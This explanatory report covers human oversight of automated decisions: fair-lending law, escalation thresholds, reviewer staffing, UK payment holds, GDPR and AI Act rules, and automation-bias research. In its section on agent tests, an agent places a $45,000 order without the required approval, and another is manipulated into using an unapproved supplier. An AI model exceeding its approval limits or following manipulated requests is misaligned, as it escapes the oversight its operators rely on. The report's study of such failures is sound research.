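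Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the same phrase, "on the basis of", when it recognised disparate impact in employment law. They also argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB answers that a neutral criterion still breaks the law if a lender uses it as a proxy for intentional discrimination. This would cover a lender that chose postcodes to keep out one ethnic group, but not the income example, where the gap is real but unintended. The CFPB accepts that some harmful policies will escape liability under the Act and regards this as Congress's choice. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the bureau acknowledged that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

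The new official commentary also creates a risk for lenders trying to narrow a gap. It bans proxies used "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by group, as quoted in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. A lender that replaced income with income after rent because the new measure predicted repayment better should be fairly safe, but one that did so only to raise group B's approvals might not be.

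Federal enforcement has largely stopped. Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) reports that the CFPB closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact. In August, the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces ECOA against some lenders, said it would no longer bring such claims "in any context". The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies". It also criticises the common practice of estimating people's race from their surnames and addresses, citing high error rates for minorities. Those errors are a problem for any monitor built on such estimates, regardless of the policy's merits.

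Other routes to a lawsuit remain open. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. Fourteen state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to such protections, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026). From January 2027, California must regularly examine many mortgage lenders for compliance with federal and state discrimination law, including a state housing law that covers discriminatory effects (Legal 500, *California Enacts AB 801, The Fair Lending Examination Act*, 2026).

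Courts could also reject the CFPB's interpretation of ECOA. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, and two more have assumed without deciding that they are allowed. Fair-housing groups and two companies sued over the new rule in May. One of the companies has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells software for reducing bias in credit models. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a second suit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

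If the rule is invalidated, ECOA protects lenders that relied on it in good faith. That protection doesn't cover claims under state law or the Fair Housing Act, so a lender that stopped comparing approval rates altogether would be taking a considerable risk.

### EU law

EU law still prohibits indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact. Directives from 2000 and 2004 prohibit it on grounds of ethnic origin and sex, respectively, in access to services, including credit. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful, whatever its intent, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The newer Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, bans discrimination on a longer list of grounds in the conditions for getting a loan, but allows different conditions when objective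 criteria justify them.

Using group membership directly is risky in the EU too. In 2018, a Finnish tribunal ordered the lender Svea Ekonomi to stop using a credit score that was based partly on sex, first language, age and place of residence. The lender had refused a man who would have got the loan if he had been a woman.

European lenders often lack the data to find indirect discrimination, because privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by letting developers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The Act counts software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not software that detects financial fraud, so these rules would cover the payment firm's instalment loans but not its card-fraud model. The Act's duties for high-risk credit scoring had not yet taken effect in late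 2026.

### Watching continuously without false alarms

A lender that tests for a gap every week will eventually find one by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and uses only that week's applications, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Testing once a year avoids this but could leave a real gap unnoticed for months.

Sequential tests let staff check the results as often as they like. In one version, the software pairs each applicant from group A with the next one from group B and ignores pairs in which both get the same result. If the groups have equal chances of approval, the remaining pairs should favour A and B equally often. The software starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 when only the applicant from A gets the loan, and by 0.8 when only the applicant from B does.

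With equal chances, the average multiplier is 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with €1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching €20, however long the game lasts. The software therefore raises the alarm at 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, even if somebody checks the score every minute for years.

If the approval rates are 60% for A and 45% for B, only A is approved in 33% of pairs and only B in 18%. The score would typically reach 20 after about 150 pairs. The same method works for a 1% limit on the error rate. When auditors check a random sample of decisions, the software can double the score for each error and multiply it by about 0.99 for each correct decision.

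A long fair period makes the test slower to detect a later gap. After 100 deciding pairs split evenly, the score has fallen to 0.13, and a new gap of the same size would take about 250 pairs to detect. Engineers can fix this by never letting the score drop below 1, but the monitor then loses its lifetime guarantee. It will raise a false alarm sooner or later, so engineers have to choose a threshold that makes this acceptably rare. A genuine alarm is a reason for somebody to find out why the gap exists, but it doesn't prove that the lender broke the law.

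### When results arrive late

The firm knows its approval rates immediately, but it may take a year to learn who repays. Suppose a new model raises the share of loans that eventually default from 4% to 8%, the firm makes 10,000 loans a month, and a tenth of defaults appear within three months. After three months, the firm has made 30,000 loans and recorded about 80 defaults, nearly all from the first month. The recorded default rate is under 0.3%, which looks excellent, but about 2,400 of the loans will eventually default.

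The firm should compare loans of the same age. At three months old, 10,000 loans made under the previous model had about 40 defaults, so 80 under the new model would be a clear warning. Missed first payments give an earlier warning, although some people who miss one have just forgotten. Until the results come in, the firm can cap its potential losses by limiting how much it lends under the new model.

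Waiting doesn't help with the people the firm refuses, because the firm never learns whether they would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects good borrowers from group B, the default figures will look fine, and the next model will train on the same incomplete records. For the same reason, the firm can't properly measure equal opportunity.

The firm could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. If it made 200 such loans of €500 and lost the full amount on 15% of them, the experiment would cost €15,000. The Consumer Credit Directive lets a firm lend only to people it judges likely to repay, so the sample could include only applicants who meet that standard but fall short of the firm's own stricter one. The firm would still learn nothing about applicants further below the cut-off.

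## Sending selected decisions to a person

Monitoring totals and groups can show the example firm that its decisions are going wrong overall, but a reviewer looks at one payment at a time, so the firm has to choose which payments to send for review. In this illustration, it escalates 0.5% of its million daily decisions, or 5,000 cases, and nobody reviews the other 995,000. At 4 minutes each, the escalated cases take 333 hours, a day's work for about 48 reviewers.

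### Choosing the cases

The simplest method is a fixed threshold, such as sending every payment above €5,000 to a person. Its results are easy to predict, so thieves can avoid review by keeping payments below the limit. It also leaves out everything else the firm knows about a payment, so reviewers may spend much of their day on routine payments, such as a furniture dealer's regular orders.

The firm could instead escalate the payments for which its model's predictions are least certain. Human review is more useful for a payment with a 40% chance of fraud than for one with a 0.01% or 99.9% chance. But a model can make a confident, wrong prediction about something that wasn't in its training data, such as a new kind of gift token. A novelty check measures how much a payment differs from anything in the training data and escalates the most unusual ones, whatever their fraud score. It will also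 escalate payments for harmless new products.

The possible loss also matters. A 1% chance of losing €5,000 costs €50 on average, while a 20% chance of losing €10 costs only €2.

In learning to defer, the most ambitious method, engineers train software on past cases that both the model and a reviewer decided, to predict which will do better on a new one. The software might learn, for instance, that reviewers are good at recognising a confused customer but bad at spotting stolen card numbers, and leave those cases to the model even when the model is unsure. If reviewers have only ever seen suspicious payments, the firm can't tell from the records how well they would judge other payments, so it also has to send them a random sample. The predictions also depend on today's reviewers being as good as the ones in the records.

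### The expected-cost rule

Suppose the model is right with probability p, a wrong decision costs w and a review costs r. Acting on the model's decision costs (1 − p)w on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)w is more than r, or

p < 1 − r/w.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided p is accurate.

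At €30 an hour, a 4-minute review costs the example firm €2, and a fraud that gets through costs €80. The firm should therefore escalate an approval when the model's confidence in it is below 1 − 2/80, or 97.5%. This threshold rises to 99.9% when the possible loss is €2,000 and falls to 80% when it is €10. All 5,000 daily reviews cost €10,000, so reviewers have to stop at least 125 frauds a day to cover that cost.

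The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right, so a firm that uses it will escalate too many cases if its reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers get 2% of these cases wrong, escalating also costs 0.02w, and the €80 threshold drops from 97.5% to 95.5%.

### When the confidence is wrong

The rule also needs an accurate p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a model overstates its chance of being right by a constant amount, the cost rises with the size of the overstatement. Suppose the example firm's model reports 98% for payments where its actual chance of being right is 96%, so the software approves them without review. Each approval costs €3.20 on average, when a review would have cost €2. At 5,000 such payments a day, the firm loses €6,000 a day compared with reviewing them.

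DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when language models escalate decisions. They had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or readers found a comment toxic, and then choose to act on the prediction or escalate. In most runs, the prompt also stated how often a simple statistical rule was right in such cases. From these runs, the researchers estimated the stated accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same company. These prompts didn't mention any costs, so neither figure is wrong in itself, but a firm that swapped one model for the other could find its review queue several times longer or nearly empty.

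The researchers then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was close to its actual accuracy on average (80% against 78%), but the estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

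A firm should check calibration separately for each type of payment. Among 1,000 approvals that the model rates 98% safe, about 20 should be fraud. If there are 40 after customers' disputes have arrived, the firm can correct the estimate or move the threshold.

### How queues grow

Forty-eight reviewers can only just do 333 hours of work, and only if the cases arrive evenly. In practice, several arrive together and then none for a while, and the minutes that reviewers lose in a quiet spell don't help them in the next rush. Besanson uses a standard queueing formula for the average wait:

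W = P / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers on duty, μ is the number of cases each can finish in an hour, λ is the number of cases arriving in an hour, and P is the chance that all the reviewers are busy when a case arrives. The example firm receives about 208 cases an hour, day and night, and each reviewer can finish 15. With 15 reviewers on duty, P is about 0.69, so the average wait is 0.69 ÷ (225 − 208.3) hours, or 2.5 minutes.

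The last column of the table assumes that a shop sends the goods 10 minutes after payment. If a case waits more than 6 minutes, too little time is left for an average review.

| Reviewers on duty | Reviewers needed per day | Share of time busy | Average wait | Cases a day that wait over 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 48 | 99% | 35 minutes | 4,100 |
| 15 | 52 | 93% | 2.5 minutes | 660 |
| 16 | 55 | 87% | 55 seconds | 100 |
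| 18 | 62 | 77% | 13 seconds | 2 |

The 48 reviewers from the simple calculation are enough to keep 14 on duty at a time, and most of their reviews would come too late. Having 18 on duty instead cuts the average wait from 35 minutes to 2.5. Reviewers would then be idle for almost a quarter of their time, which a manager trying to cut costs might mistake for overstaffing.

The formula also assumes that cases arrive at a steady average rate. If an attack doubles the number of escalations for an hour while 16 reviewers are on duty, about 177 cases pile up. A new case then waits about 44 minutes, and the team needs more than five hours to catch up.

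Besanson concludes that a company has to set its escalation rules and staffing together. If the fraud team raises the escalation rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the company has 1,000 more cases to review each day and needs at least nine more reviewers. The committee should see the escalation rate and the number of reviewers together.

A review also has to finish inside the reversibility window, or it can't change the outcome. When the wait is too long, Besanson's remedies include hiring more reviewers, blocking that type of action, and tightening the escalation rule so that cases go to a person earlier. Tightening the rule could lengthen the wait, since by his own account it sends more cases to the queue. Reviewers can also take the cases with the nearest deadline first, so that a concert ticket goes ahead of a pair of shoes. For instant deliveries, no number of reviewers will help, and the software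 has to decide alone.

### When nobody answers

In Besanson's purchase-order example, the software holds every order of €50,000 or more and sends it to the company's procurement managers. They have 600 seconds to approve, refuse or change it, and if nobody answers, the software denies the order. The company sets the threshold and the time limit in consultation with its lawyers and the manager responsible for purchasing.

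Denial is a sensible default for most orders, because somebody can usually place the order again tomorrow, while the supplier may not agree to cancel it. But ten minutes seems short. The order can't do any harm while the software holds it, so the company could allow a whole day unless the price offer is about to expire or the stock is about to run out. With a 10-minute limit, every large order placed during the managers' weekly meeting would fail. A timeout in SARC is also more disruptive than a refusal, because the agent makes a new plan and continues if a manager refuses an order, but its whole run ends if the time runs out.

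Denying an order is harmful when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the refrigeration unit that stores a hospital's vaccines fails, and the hospital's agent tries to order a €60,000 replacement at 2 am. If all the managers are asleep, the software denies the order and the vaccines spoil. The hospital could have the software phone a second group of people when the first doesn't answer, or give the agent advance permission for a smaller step, such as hiring a refrigerated van for the night. In general, the default should be whichever outcome is easier to correct afterwards, which may differ between two orders of the same size.

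The firm should record "no answer" separately from "refused". Otherwise, a report to the committee could list 660 refusals a day and make the reviewers look diligent when the firm is short of staff and nobody opened those cases.

### Holding a payment to make time

A firm can delay the action to give the reviewer more time. UK banks and other payment firms used to have until the end of the next business day to make or refuse a transfer, according to the BBC's *Banks to put four-day hold on suspicious payments*. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have let them hold some suspicious transfers until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order.

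The rule covers transfers in sterling within the UK that the payer has authorised. It excludes payments started by the recipient, so it wouldn't apply to the example firm's card payments. By the end of the next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer brought about the payment through fraud or dishonesty. It must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons and anything they need to do, unless that would be unlawful. The bank can use the time only to contact the payer or others, such as the police, to find out whether to make the payment. It must cover any charges and interest the delay causes.

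The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that "reasonable grounds" means more than speculation, and that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. A novelty check alone would therefore be a weak basis for a hold. The bank must release the payment as soon as it establishes that it should, and may not wait the full four days as a matter of policy. These conditions matter to customers because the bank doesn't have to compensate them for wider losses, such as a missed investment.

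The rule has no equivalent of SARC's denial by default. Banks asked the FCA what to do if they still suspected fraud after four days but had found nothing to confirm it. The FCA replied that a delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment. Each bank therefore has to work out its own answer in advance. Refusing may not protect the victim, since somebody who trusts the fraudster can try again through another bank. The guidance allows banks to use the delay to talk the victim out of paying.

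Nobody has yet shown how much fraud the holds prevent. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that the monthly value of scams in which victims authorise the transfer was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. The PSR's own rule requiring banks to reimburse most victims started on 7 October 2024, about three weeks before the holds. Frontier Economics credits at least part of the fall to reimbursement but couldn't control for everything else that affects fraud. Its technical report treats the hold rule as background and doesn't estimate its effect. Separating the effects of the two rules would be hard because a bank that has to reimburse victims has a much better reason to hold suspicious payments.

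*Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*, by Seers for Reuters, reports that losses to these scams rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, which seems to contradict the fall. The figure comes from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, which counts claims when banks close them, while Frontier Economics counts scams when they happen. Victims of investment scams can take years to notice, so many of the 2025 claims are probably for scams that happened before the new rules.

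Frontier Economics also found that stronger fraud controls had made some payments harder, but it found limited evidence of wider harm. A 2025 survey by the PSR suggests that consumers will accept "slightly slower" payments in return for safety, but a hold of four business days is a longer delay than that. The FCA expects banks to record the grounds for each hold, how long it lasted and whether the payment went ahead. Those records could eventually make it possible to count how many holds stopped a fraud and how many only delayed legitimate payments.

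### Tests of AI agents

An AI agent can decide for itself when to ask a person. In *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), agents running a supermarket supply chain read a set of written rules before each action, reasoned about them, and then went ahead, corrected themselves or escalated. The paper reports that across four scripted scenarios, each with ten different wordings, the agents made the right decision 95% of the time, with no false escalations.

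| Scenario | Right decision | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read sales data | Go ahead | 10 of 10 |
| Place a $45,000 order | Escalate | 9 of 10 |
| Contact a supplier who isn't on the approved list | Switch to an approved supplier | 9 of 10 |
| Change supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 |

All 19 escalations were justified, but there should have been 20. A $45,000 order was not escalated, although the rules required approval above $10,000. A single line of code comparing each order with that limit would have caught all ten orders. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding such a fixed check where a company needs certainty. The failure with the unapproved supplier is also worrying, because that scenario began with a manipulated request and a real attacker could keep rewording it.

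The absence of false escalations means little. Only 20 runs gave the agents a chance to escalate needlessly, and half of those only involved reading data. The rules also required a person to confirm every irreversible action, including any purchase order, so the agents never had to tell a routine order from a risky one. Even if all the runs were independent, no false escalations in 20 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, and one missed escalation in 20 with a miss rate of about 20%. Ten wordings of the same case aren't independent, so the uncertainty is greater. To show a miss rate below 1%, a company would need about 300 varied cases without a miss.

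Bandara and colleagues also claim that rules work better inside an agent's reasoning than in an outside check. They measured how much time the reasoning added (0.65 seconds on average) but didn't compare its accuracy with that of an outside check or of agents without rules. The study shows that the design can work in one company's workflow. That is a useful result for a prototype, but it doesn't justify letting agents handle large orders alone.

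DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran a larger test with a clear standard for when to escalate. They assumed that a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. The table gives the share of correct choices between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
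| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Both models did best when they were given the costs and allowed to reason about them, but GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly in about one case in eight. Further training raised Qwen's score to almost 100%, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on, but the prompt gave the model its accuracy, so it only had to do the arithmetic. Without that figure, the model produced an unfounded one and its score fell to about 84%. A firm can do the comparison in ordinary code if it knows the model's accuracy, but it can't rely on the model to supply that figure. Both models are small by current standards, so newer ones may do better, though size didn't predict how readily the models escalated.

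*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports better results for an agent that questions customers and passes some of them to staff. More than 90% of its handovers were justified, and it handed over more than 90% of the customers who needed a person. Almost one in ten of those customers could still have been left with the agent.

A justified escalation can also come too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that staff were much less able to rescue a chat once the customer's frustration had built up. Part of the difference may come from the customers rather than the timing, since angry customers are harder to please whenever a person steps in.

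Stepping in too early also causes problems. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, examined 13 tasks that failed because of how a person took part. A language model acting as judge attributed seven of the failures to premature intervention and the other six to redundant or distracting input. It found no misleading advice in any of them.

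## What the law requires of human reviewers and how well they perform

For most card payments, the example firm can choose which cases a person sees. But European law limits how far the firm can leave software to make decisions that seriously affect someone's life, such as refusing an instalment loan. The law relies on human reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, but experiments suggest that reviewers often miss them.

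### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice reads this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. A declined card payment for a pair of shoes probably isn't significant enough.

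Software may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a firm cannot avoid the ban by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The human involvement has to be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

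In the SCHUFA case (2023), a lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the details as trade secrets and argued that the lender had made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

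The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation of their score, because the lender couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made and the agency wouldn't have to. If the example firm sold its loan scores to other lenders, it could legally be making those lenders' decisions without knowing who the applicants were or what they wanted to borrow.

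The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much. A lender that departs from the score in 1 case out of 100 looks much like the lenders in the SCHUFA case, while one that departs from it in 1 out of 5 has a better argument that it doesn't rely on the score too heavily. How often staff overturn the software therefore matters legally, and a falling rate is also a sign of growing deference.

In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the Court added that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of how the software used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. This helps applicants who want a person to reconsider a refusal, since it's hard to contest one without knowing what caused it.

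### The UK's looser rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, UK firms have been able to let software make significant decisions on almost any lawful ground. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

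Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Firms must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

An EU lender needs one of the exceptions before its software can refuse anyone, but a UK lender usually doesn't. Once either lender may automate, it only has to review the refusals that people contest. If the software refuses 1,000 loans and 5% of those applicants ask for a human review, reviewers will read 50 files. The other 950 may have accepted a correct decision, or they may not have known they could ask.

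### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The right-hand column below applies Article 14 to the example firm's instalment loans.

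| What overseers must be able to do | What the firm could provide (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A warning that the model has seen few self-employed applicants |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Monthly figures showing when each reviewer agreed with a wrong score |
| Interpret its output correctly | A note that about 1 in 10 borrowers with this score default |
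| Disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that approves a loan the model would refuse |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it | A control that halts automatic refusals |

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who needs a manager's signature for every override arguably lacks the necessary authority.

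Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which makes the reviewer's job less clear. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers a provider that has tuned a hiring system to a statistical measure of fairness. The deployer's overseer isn't bound by that measure and has to consider EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and the judgement of courts. It can be hard to tell whether the overseer has relied too much on the software, because there is no agreed right answer to compare the decision with.

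The EU's Omnibus amendments gave firms more time to prepare for the high-risk duties. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

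Detailed guidance is also incomplete. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), is a general briefing. Harmonised standards should turn Article 14 into technical requirements that providers can follow to show compliance. These were still unfinished in May 2026, according to a contributor to the European Commission's online forum.

Algorithmic trading falls outside these duties for now. ESMA says it isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, though the list of such uses is subject to review every year. Trading firms still have to follow the financial rules described earlier, and having a trader authorise each order doesn't exempt them. ESMA still considers the trading algorithmic if an algorithm has chosen the price, quantity or timing.

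### One system or every action

The forum discussion *Article 14 at runtime* concerns what a firm has to show when an AI agent takes thousands of actions. The opening post argues that testing the agent before release isn't enough, because an agent with permission to read, export and delete data could combine harmless steps into a theft. It therefore proposes recording a decision for every consequential action, with the reason for permitting it, refusing it or sending it to a person. It also proposes giving each risk score a range, because a score of 0.4 that could lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 calls for more caution than one between 0.35 and 0.45.

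Remy Wehrung, another user, replied that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. He warned against treating every action as suspect and pointed out that regulators don't supervise banks by reading each employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answered that banks do score every transaction and send a small share to staff. He argued that outsiders would need a record of the agent's actions to check the firm's explanation for the permissions.

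Neither side speaks for the Commission, and the post also promotes an open-source tool that produces such records. The text of Article 14 gives some support to Wehrung, since it requires a system that people can oversee and doesn't generally require them to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could also have required a person to confirm every other high-risk decision.

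However, a firm could hardly prove that oversight works without records of individual actions. The example firm can log a million decisions a day cheaply, though its reviewers can read only 5,000. By mid-May the two users largely agreed that a firm needs both a justification for the permissions and a record of their use.

### How often people follow a wrong machine

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. They gave some students an automated aid as well, and told them it was very reliable but could fail, while the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, users followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

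Experienced reviewers are misled less often by wrong automated suggestions, but they still make many errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified breast scans alongside a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 45%.

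The problem persists with newer systems. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors could consult a language model's advice on six cases. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Training didn't prevent the errors from lowering scores, but the trial can't show whether it reduced their effect because every doctor had been trained.

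People also adopt a system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applications with simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favored one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases.

### The Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment

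The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with professionals, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work. To simulate repaying a loan, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return.

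The researchers then trained two kinds of software to predict who would do well. The "fair" version used age, education, income and a questionnaire score. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, and the rest had either the fair or the generic version of it. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Those with the generic version knew that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

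Even when the software gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair version no more often than the generic one, though most would have earned more by following either version every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

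The software still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair version, that preference disappeared, and with the generic version they favoured men. The generic version also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair version didn't remove the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

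Override rates can therefore fail to reveal the software's influence on reviewers. The professionals disagreed with the software so often that a lender counting overrides would have thought they were independent, yet the discriminatory software still shifted their choices. To detect this effect, the lender would have to compare approval rates between groups both before and after human review.

The experiment simplified real hiring and lending, since the professionals saw short profiles instead of meeting anyone and earned about €4 to €6. But the incentive to discriminate was realistic. In the researchers' checks, the generic hiring software, which discriminated, was right 91% of the time and the fair version 85%, so a reviewer paid for results had a reason to prefer the generic one.

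In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants discussed their own work. They said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software and complained that they seldom learned whether a decision had been right.

### What helps reviewers find errors

Simply telling people about the problem has had limited success, yet the law requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of it. The cockpit students knew that their aid could fail, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals knew that the generic software could discriminate.

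In a later cockpit experiment (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that pairs missed events and followed wrong instructions from the automated aid as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events when the aid gave no warning. The AI Act's rule of two confirmations could still help, because it requires people to check separately, whereas the cockpit pairs worked together.

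Explaining an AI's advice doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch its errors, because a plausible explanation can make an error more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that prompted users to think for themselves by making them decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though users liked them less. Skitka and colleagues also found that people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The example firm could have loan reviewers record a view before they see the model's score, but each review would take longer, so the firm might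 need more reviewers.

Rare errors are especially hard to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target, as airport staff search X-rays for weapons. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In a follow-up study, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses. The firm could similarly put cases with known errors into the review queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

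The firm has to decide what counts as an error before it can plant one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes first describing the task, its risks and its outcomes. In its worked example, software scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100, and the main risk is that it scores some applicants below their true suitability. The outcomes include the job performance of the people hired, but that doesn't show whether the software turned away good applicants. Planted cases could reveal such mistakes if experienced interviewers had already judged the applicants in them suitable.

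### When review makes decisions worse

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose the software is wrong in a share e of the cases they see. They correct a share c of those mistakes, but wrongly reverse a share w of the correct decisions. If both kinds of error matter equally, review improves accuracy only when

ec > (1 − e)w.

In an illustrative case, the payment firm's software is wrong in 10% of the 5,000 payments it escalates each day. Reviewers correct 60% of the 500 mistakes and wrongly reverse 5% of the 4,500 correct decisions. They fix 300 errors and add 225, a small improvement. If a better model is wrong in 5% of cases, the same reviewers fix 150 errors and add about 238, so the firm would make fewer errors by leaving these cases to the software.

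*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do harm when the AI was better. A firm should therefore measure its reviewers' performance again whenever it improves the model.

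### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

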